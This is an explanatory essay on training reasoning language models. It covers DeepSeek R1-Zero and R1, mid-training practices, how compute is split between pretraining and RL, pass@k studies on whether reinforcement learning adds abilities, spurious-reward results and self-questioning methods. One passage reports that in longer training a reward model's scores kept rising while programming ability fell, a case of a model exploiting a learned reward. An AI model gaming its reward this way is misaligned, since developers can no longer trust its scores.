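DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without one kind of human data, the examples of reasoning that developers normally use for fine-tuning. The team suspected that imitating human solutions might hold a model back, because people often don't write down the checking and second thoughts that helped them reach an answer. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can do without such examples. It doesn't show whether imitation would have held the model back, because the team reports no matching model that started from human solutions.

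The base model was still pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which *DeepSeek-R1* says included a great deal of mathematics, code and written reasoning. According to the paper, this data allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

Some of this text was written by AI models. DeepSeek used ordinary web pages and e-books and says it did not deliberately add synthetic data, but the web pages already contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned indirectly from other AI systems, some of which had been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

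Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero was trained on an enormous number of worked solutions before reinforcement learning began, so the order of its training is closer to that of the original AlphaGo.

Reinforcement learning also provided much less feedback than pretraining. The model predicted 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it received only one score for each of about 5.3 million answers, most of which were hundreds or thousands of tokens long. A few million scores could change the model's behaviour this much only because it already had most of the knowledge and skills it needed.

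### Why DeepSeek-R1 brought human-style examples back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a solution. Only the final answer and the markers earned a reward, so training did not encourage readable reasoning. The model was also weak at tasks outside its training, such as following detailed instructions and writing.

DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

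1. **Cold start.** The base model imitates a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning.
2. **First reinforcement learning.** The method is the same as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language.
3. **Second fine-tuning.** The stage-two model writes about 600,000 correct and readable solutions. The team adds 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trains the original base model on the whole collection.
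4. **Second reinforcement learning.** This mixes checkable questions with general requests, for which other models estimate how helpful and safe each answer is.

Humans contributed mainly the style of the cold-start examples. R1-Zero generated the original solutions, and a program kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational tone. Another language model then produced more examples by imitating their edits, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says the motive was mainly to improve the product, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. The team also warns that this style can lead people to trust the model too much, and that it reflects design choices rather than human-like intelligence.

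The scores after each stage were:

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL | Second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad, CNMO 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
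| Open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold start began again from the base model, which had scored 15.6%, so a few thousand human-style examples raised the score to 59.0% before any new reinforcement learning. The fall from R1-Zero's 77.9% is therefore not evidence that the examples did damage. Most of the reasoning in them came from R1-Zero, which had found it by trial and error, so imitation passed on much of what R1-Zero had learned with a small fraction of the computation.

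R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and R1-Zero scored 77.9%, a difference of less than one question on a 30-question contest. On the Chinese olympiad, R1 finished more than nine points below R1-Zero. DeepSeek doesn't explain this gap. The examples may have steered R1 towards weaker methods, but R1 was also trained with a language reward, on many other tasks, and with less than half as much computing time for reinforcement learning. The comparison can't separate these possible causes.

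DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, while with it the model kept to one language. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered programming scores slightly, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer readable reasoning. Like the penalty in Diplodocus, the reward was needed to preserve a human convention that success at the task did not require.

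The last stage brought the largest gain on open-ended requests, from 62.1% to 87.6%. The reward model for helpfulness behind this gain was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by DeepSeek-V3 rather than people. DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. In longer training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the language model got worse at programming. The team had avoided this problem in R1-Zero by having a program check the answers.

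### What developers do in 2026

Current models still start with imitation and move on to reinforcement learning, but the boundary between the two has become less clear. Many developers now add *mid-training*, in which the model still learns to predict text, but from longer and more carefully chosen material. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) explains that developers do this because ordinary pretraining includes almost no examples of *agents*, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. Fine-tuning can supply such examples, but they are mostly synthetic, and very long fine-tuning can make later reinforcement learning less effective.

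That paper's recipe relies mainly on records of people at work, including whole software projects, the history of changes to them and the logs produced when programmers built them. A large model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 11.7 to 15.7 after training on 280 billion tokens of this material. Its score on an easier test rose by only 1.4 points. The researchers measured both gains after the same fine-tuning, so the results show a better starting point for reinforcement learning but not how much reinforcement learning would then improve the model.

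Yandex trained a model on 17.5 trillion tokens and then, before fine-tuning, on examples of reasoning and tool use (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). Yandex found that reasoning examples alone did not make the model a strong agent, but adding examples of tool use improved both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed.

This also changes what "base model" means. On 96.7% of the 2026 AIME questions, at least one of 32 answers sampled from Yandex's base model was correct (pass@32). Nearly every group of 32 answers would therefore contain a correct one from the first step of reinforcement learning. Such a model has already had some of the training that R1-Zero had to get from trial and error, so a result that starts from it is weaker evidence of what ordinary human text provides.

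*K2-Horizon*, a set of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has one of the most fully documented pipelines. As *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes, the largest model went through these stages:

1. Pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens.
2. Mid-training on another 1.9 trillion, which includes long documents, reasoning and records of agents at work. The length of text the model can handle at once grows from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.
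3. Reinforcement learning of five separate copies, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions.
4. Merging the five copies into one by combining their parameters, which takes a few minutes and keeps most of the gains.
5. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that address the remaining weaknesses, such as unfamiliar formats for agent tasks.

Here, reinforcement learning comes before the main fine-tuning stage. There is no separate cold start, although the agent records and instructions in mid-training probably prepare the model in much the same way. Even a well-prepared start may not be enough. When the team applied the mathematics training to a late version of its smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters, the model's answers lost their variety, and the team had to alternate between mathematics and programming.

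DeepSeek has kept the cold start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, from which the company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks. Each specialist first imitated good examples from its field and was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. DeepSeek combined more than ten specialists by training a single new model, which wrote its own answers and learned to match the specialists' probabilities at every token. Like AlphaGo Zero's search, the specialists gave the new model detailed guidance in situations it had reached by itself.

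Practice on agent tasks takes far more computation. The model may run commands, read the results and edit files for hundreds of steps before a program checks whether the task is done. Every attempt needs its own *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment where mistakes do no harm, and DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands of these at once. A long task with a single reward at the end is likely to produce groups in which every attempt fails, which helps explain why developers put so much effort into mid-training.

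For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers against written criteria, and training improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek says this requires only a small amount of human annotation. People still have to decide what a good answer is, through the criteria and a limited set of examples.

Even in pretraining, a smaller share of the data now comes from people. About 10 trillion tokens of the *K2-Horizon* data are synthetic, meaning the team generated them instead of collecting them. DeepSeek, however, filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data because training on it could make models worse. These policies may be compatible, since text generated for a purpose and then checked can be much better than machine text found on the web.

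### The share of computing spent on reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost much less than its pretraining. It ran for about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $202,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed during pretraining. At 35%, pretraining would have taken about 2.6 million chip-hours, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning about 4% as many. If the chips ran slower during pretraining, that percentage would be lower.

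At least one later model used more computation for training after pretraining than for pretraining itself. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported this for its programming model in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026). The company kept the previous version's base model and scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold. It gives no absolute figures, however, and a specialised model built on a small base could exceed its pretraining computation with a modest amount of further training. Pretraining still accounts for most of the computation in *K2-Horizon*, where reinforcement learning took 4.7 days.

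Few developers publish enough to calculate reinforcement learning's share of training compute, and Epoch AI describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin. The share also depends on whether one counts operations or chip time. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating answers, which uses them less efficiently, and Epoch AI assumes they run at only 5–20% of peak speed. If reinforcement learning made up 20% of the operations and ran at half the efficiency of pretraining, it would take a third of the chip time.

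*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways to divide a fixed training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. When the budget was small, giving most of it to pretraining worked best, because more reinforcement learning couldn't make up for weak pretraining. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and the best share for reinforcement learning increased.

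*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a partly different result. In its mathematical model, pretraining gets the largest share of compute, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the experiments may have covered only budgets at which the share is still rising. Neither gives much evidence about the right split for a model thousands of times larger.

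Cursor's experience with its next model, Composer 2, suggests that heavy reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for a better starting model. The company took an open base model, Kimi K2.5, and pretrained it further on data that was mostly code before beginning large-scale reinforcement learning. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the extra pretraining was meant to improve the model's knowledge and underlying programming ability. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that the better a model became at predicting its pretraining text, the better it performed after reinforcement learning.

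## Does reinforcement learning teach a language model anything its human text did not?

R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It may have learned new mathematics, or it may have become more reliable at finding answers the base model could already produce occasionally. An average score can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that solves every problem half the time scores the same 50% as one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

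Researchers try to tell whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes a model more reliable by measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With ten attempts at each problem, a model that solves every problem half the time reaches 99.9%, while one that always solves the same half of the problems stays at 50%. If reinforcement learning only improves reliability, the base model should catch up with the trained model when both get many attempts, but if it adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead.

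To reduce the role of luck, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random k of the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 3 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 is about 1% and pass@64 is 58%.

### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and drew between 128 and 1,024 answers to each question. On all six tests, the trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up and then passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one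 test, Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. The researchers found the same pattern with programming problems and problems with pictures.

The trained models also solved few problems that the base models had not. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions on AIME 2024 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

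Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through a training run of their own, on 2,000 competition problems with another 821 held back for testing:

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
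| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training raises the first problem to 90% and drops the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. Something like this seems to have happened, since after training there were more problems the model always solved and more it never solved.

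Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning only changes how likely a model is to give solutions that the base model could already produce. Sampling more varied answers from the trained model, or giving it 32 attempts per question in training instead of 8, helped a little but didn't close the gap with the base model.

A small Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence of a basic difference between imitation and reinforcement learning, but R1's reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning on a far larger base model. The contrast therefore shows only that the small model's own attempts were a poor source of new methods.

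The training in these experiments was also short. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400.

### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly brings out what is already there, the reward may not need to be very accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took this to its limit. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that had less and less to do with the right answer, and measured the gain on the MATH-500 test:

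| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the 21-point gain must have come from something already in the model. One candidate is the model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more.

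Shao and colleagues attribute the ability of random rewards to push a model in a particular direction to the limit that GRPO sets on how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability, a token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, which it can never reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. The limit does stop the same token from falling below 72%. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and tokens that were already likely become more likely.

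The increased use of code accounts for less than half of the observed gain. If answers with and without code had kept their old accuracies, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would have lifted the overall score from about 49% to 58%.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Shao and colleagues tested models on AIME 2025, which took place after the models' training data ends. They found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and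 +4.5 points.

Their Llama and OLMo models gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse, so for a while the effect seemed peculiar to Qwen. It now looks broader. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" that were strings of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the random tokens, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

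These results show that a large gain on a familiar test is poor evidence of new ability, because random rewards can produce a large gain too. I don't think they show that correct rewards do no more than random ones.

### Habits that were there before training

DeepSeek drew attention to the way R1-Zero stopped and corrected itself. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and it showed the same behaviour. Some of its answers included "Aha!" or "Wait, I'm overthinking", and in others it went back to check for an error. Reinforcement learning made this behaviour more common, but the R1-Zero answers that showed it were not necessarily more accurate.

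Some of the growth in answer length may also be an artifact of the training formula. The standard version of GRPO divides each answer's update by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker correction per token than a short one. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

They also found that a base model's score can depend heavily on the prompt template. Averaged over five tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0% with R1-Zero's template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 38.2% with no template. A model that starts training with the wrong template can therefore raise its score a great deal by learning how to present an answer, and the gain will look like progress in mathematics.

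Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured correctness and formatting separately in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A short period of training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share in the required format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, while the share that was correct regardless of format changed much less. The features inside the model that training strengthened mostly related to step breaks, operators and other structural elements. Adding those features directly to the base model's internal activity, without training, brought its score to 19.2%.

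In a related model they picked out 29 school-level problems that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and sampled the base model 64 times on each. It solved all 29. This was a fairly easy test, because "wrong" meant that the base model failed when it always chose its most probable next token. When it sampled normally, it solved these problems 23.5% of the time on the first attempt.

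### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given many attempts can get an answer right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per question would have a 64% chance of including the right answer, and would get about 19 of the 30 questions right on average. A base model that catches up at k = 1,024 might be doing so partly by guessing.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that a correct answer may be a lucky guess. They removed AIME questions that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and read the solutions to the hardest ones by hand. The base model solved seven questions that it got right less than 5% of the time. Excluding one unclear case, it gave at least one sound solution to five of the other six. The trained model did so for four out of six. Programming is better evidence, because a program that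 passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess, and the base models caught up with the trained ones there too.

The hand checks show that guesswork doesn't explain the whole result, but they cover very few problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) mentions other researchers whose results are more favourable to reinforcement learning when they mark the reasoning as well as the final answer.

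### Longer training and harder problems

A second reply is that the training was too short or used the wrong problems. Du and colleagues restarted their small model from an apparent plateau and trained it for another 2,000 steps. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting can't explain. But that score measures single attempts, so it doesn't show whether the model could now solve problems it couldn't solve before. The ProRL project reports that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, especially on artificial puzzles where the base model does badly. But in Yue and colleagues' run, more training steadily reduced that range, so training length alone doesn't determine whether it grows.

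Cai and colleagues blame the choice of problems. The questions that would extend a model's range are the ones it always gets wrong, and GRPO can't learn from those. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Sample 256 answers to each practice problem, to find those the model solves very rarely or never.
2. Have a teacher model write worked solutions to a few problems near that limit, and train the model to imitate them.
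3. Continue with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

After three rounds of the new method, five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained an average of 9.8 percentage points on pass@256 across three mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average by 0.5 points. The five base models had left 538 problems unsolved between them. After training with the new method, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, for a net gain of 188.

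The gain does not come from rewards alone, since each round also added between 20 and 43 worked solutions. The paper has no comparison with a model that learned to imitate those solutions but got no reinforcement learning afterwards. A few dozen examples are very little data, but they may be what allowed the model to solve the new problems.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models had already learned from a version of DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 questions on the first attempt and only 16.7% of them within 256 attempts. If the test cut its answers short, for example, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

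Ordinary reinforcement learning averaged −0.5, but individual results varied widely. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% without a teacher, and lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The Qwen3-8B result does not fit a general rule that reinforcement learning never extends a model's range, or that it always narrows it.

### Looking things up in several steps

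A model answers a maths question in one uninterrupted piece of writing, whereas an agent can act, see what happens and act again, so reinforcement learning might be able to teach it more. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search a small collection of paragraphs up to five times per question.

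Some questions needed two independent searches, such as one comparing two people. Others needed two searches in sequence, such as the nationality of a certain film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. The researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on 200 questions. Another copy imitated expert searches for the same 200. They then counted how many of 100 test questions of each kind a model solved at least once in 64 attempts:

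| Type of question | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The sequential questions reversed the usual pattern. The base model was slightly ahead on one attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%, but the trained model pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can expand what an agent can do.

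The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. After training, the model solved five sequential questions it had missed before and missed one it had solved. If each of those six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training did not cover, three questions changed in each direction.

The difference from imitation is clearer. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine sequential questions that the imitating model did not, and missed only one that the imitating model solved. Imitation also made the searches much more uniform: in 64 attempts at a question, the imitating model tried an average of 15 different sequences of searches, compared with about 40 for the base model and 46 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Training on 200 expert examples removed much of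 the base model's variety without teaching the imitating model enough to match the base model's skill.

Zhai and colleagues also describe the mechanism as "reweighting", in which training favoured strategies the base model already used, particularly better ways of reasoning about what it had found. Yue and colleagues describe a similar effect in mathematics. The two papers disagree more about whether to call the result a new ability than about what training does.

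### An experiment with known training data

In all of these studies, nobody outside the developers knows exactly what the base models were trained on, so a problem that looks new may closely resemble one somewhere in trillions of tokens of training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on problems generated by a program.

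Each problem was a chain of arithmetic set in a story, such as one about the numbers of animals in several zoos. The researchers could set the number of operations and change the story without changing the arithmetic. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

The models first learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. The results depended on both the practice problems and the test:

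- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. This is Yue and colleagues' result again.
- On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only sometimes, practice at that level raised pass@128 as well.
- The same practice also helped with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's success rate was close to zero even with 128 attempts.

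Pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points when the difficulty of the practice problems was well chosen. Practice on problems that were too easy or far too hard didn't extend the models' range in this way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's range only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are ones the model usually, but not always, fails to solve.

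A further experiment varied the pretraining data. Most of the problems in it used one kind of story, and a small share used a second kind, always with the simplest arithmetic. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on both kinds at all levels of difficulty. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to it. At 1%, the model succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. The pretraining text had to contain the basic pieces, but it did not need examples of the long solutions that the model eventually produced.

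The researchers also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training, which in this study meant more text prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations. For problems of that difficulty, spending most of the computation on mid-training and a little on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. For the hardest problems, spending most of it on reinforcement learning worked better, and a combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

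This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than refine answers a model could already produce, and it explains why earlier studies disagreed. Standard mathematics tests resemble the first case, since base models have been trained on a lot of similar material. The experiment's weakness is that a tiny network that does arithmetic about zoos may not behave like a model trained on much of the internet, and nobody can locate the limits of a large model's abilities as precisely.

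### How many attempts count as being able?

The dispute also depends on what it means for a base model to be "able" to solve a problem. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this set includes every problem whose answer fits within the permitted length, because a language model gives every possible next token, and therefore every possible text, some probability, however small. No training could add to the set. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

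A limit on attempts makes the claim meaningful, but then the answer depends on the limit. Cai and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 256 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. It might be 1% or one in a trillion. Training that raises a success rate from 1% to 80% has made the model reliable. If it starts from one in a trillion, the ordinary description is that the model has learned to solve the problem. There is no natural point between them at which one description takes over from the other, so it is more informative to report how many attempts a solution takes before and after training. (Theorists call the probability that the starting policy gives to good answers its *coverage*.)

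Shifting probability can also produce a new ability. If training raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 95% at each step of a 20-step task, its success rate on the whole task rises from about one in a million to 36%. The model has learned no new action at any step, but the whole task would count as a new ability in a test that allows 256 attempts. The small models that went from 10 operations to 20 may have improved this way.

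AlphaGo is a useful test of the argument because self-play clearly made its policy better at Go. If the imitation policy still won about 20% of its games against the self-play policy, it had a 97% chance of winning at least one game in 16. Someone judging by pass@16 would wrongly conclude that self-play had taught the policy almost nothing, since it could already beat the stronger player within 16 tries. Pass@16 is misleading here because a Go player has to win the game it is playing and can't play 16 and keep the best.

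Yue and colleagues compare language models with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and kept improving with no obvious ceiling. They suggest that a language model cannot start from random output because there are far too many possible texts. It needs pretraining to find rewards, but they suggest that pretraining also holds it back, because most departures from what it has read are nonsense and earn nothing, so training keeps returning to familiar methods. That may be true of short training on a fixed set of questions, but starting from human data does not always limit a model this way. AlphaGo Master also started from human data and went far beyond human play, though it had tree search and opponents that improved along with it, which GRPO on a fixed set of questions lacks.

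The fairer test, one attempt or many, depends on how the answers are used. A chatbot user usually reads one reply, and one right answer among 256 is no help if there is no way to identify it. A reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a program, makes the many attempts usable, and a loss of variety then makes the model less useful. Variety probably mattered in AlphaGo too, where the search worked better with the imitation policy than with the stronger self-play policy.

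## How much human input can be removed from training a reasoning model?

Researchers have tried removing each kind of human input from the training of reasoning models: worked solutions, answers, questions and pretraining text. Large models can be trained without human worked solutions, but the experiments that remove all human text use tiny models or narrow formal languages.

### Worked solutions and answers

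R1-Zero showed that a strong base model can learn to reason without human worked solutions. These solutions can still help, and in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) tested how many a model needs. The model's main task was to decide whether two numbers in a company's reports refer to the same fact. Eight professional annotators wrote out the reasoning for 10,000 examples, and two financial experts checked it. Another 100,000 examples had only the correct answer.

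An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an F1 score of 78.4 after imitating the 10,000 explanations and then practising by reinforcement learning, compared with 74.3 after reinforcement learning alone. F1 falls when a model misses true matches or reports false ones. Most of the explanations added little, since the model scored 77.2 with only 1,000 of them. It still scored 77.7 when the researchers used a language model to introduce errors into a quarter of those 1,000. The explanations seem to have taught the model a procedure, which it could then refine through practice.

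The team then had a larger Qwen model write 1,000 explanations, guided by a description of the steps and two human examples. On annual reports, training with these gave an F1 score of 83.6, compared with 83.2 for training with the 10,000 human explanations. But every case in this task follows the same procedure, and Pang and colleagues do not extend the finding to competition mathematics or programming, where each problem may need its own approach. The training still used the 100,000 correct answers.

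Other methods use human-written questions without their answers. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on past AIME questions and rewarded only how its reasoning steps were connected. A program groups similar steps, such as calculating or checking, and links two groups whenever one follows the other. The reward is higher when neighbouring groups are closely linked and when it takes few links to get from any group to any other.

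The model's average on four mathematics tests rose from 64.5% to 72.2%, slightly above the 71.7% it reached when rewarded for correct answers. Rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer gave 71.1%. The experiments with coin-toss rewards had a somewhat similar result. When such different rewards lead to nearly the same score, much of the gain probably comes from abilities the model already had. This Qwen model had been trained to reason before the experiment.

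### Letting the model write its own questions

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the questions as well. One model both sets programming puzzles and solves them, and Python supplies the answers. Each puzzle has a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. Training repeats this loop:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a new program and input.
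2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, gives two different results or uses packages that could do damage. Otherwise, the output completes the puzzle.
3. The model tries to work out a missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python checks the result.
4. A correct solution earns 1. A wrong one costs 0.5, or 1 if the format is wrong too.
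5. The puzzle itself earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that solved it, but nothing if all or none of them did. With eight attempts, a puzzle that the model solves twice earns 0.75.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both jobs, comparing each reward with the average for the same job and type of puzzle.

The reward in step 5 is higher for puzzles that the model can solve only occasionally. As the model improves, it has to write harder puzzles to earn the same reward. The researchers supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input, and say the loop could have started without it.

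Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in programming, this method raised the average over programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of the same size, which had practised on human questions. However, the earlier model had started from general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. When both methods start from that model, human questions do slightly better:

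| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Human questions | Programming | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 |

Even so, training on programming puzzles it made up itself improved the model's mathematics score by almost 11 points. Some of that gain may have little to do with the puzzles, since even random rewards helped a related Qwen model. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points overall from Absolute Zero, and among the Qwen programming models, larger ones gained more. What a model learned in pretraining therefore matters a great deal, even when nobody supplies any questions.

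Python can't check the answer to a question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used agreement instead. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each of them ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. This is highest, at 1, when half the answers agree, and falls to 0 when all of them do. The Solver then trains on questions for which three to seven of the ten answers agreed.

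With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models started to decline sooner. Training rewards the Solver's most common answer even when it is wrong, and one likely cause of the decline is that this answer becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. VentureBeat reports that the most common answer was correct 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third.

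In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a model only a prompt describing the kind of problem to write. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A version specialised in programming, which wrote its own tests, improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on contest problems.

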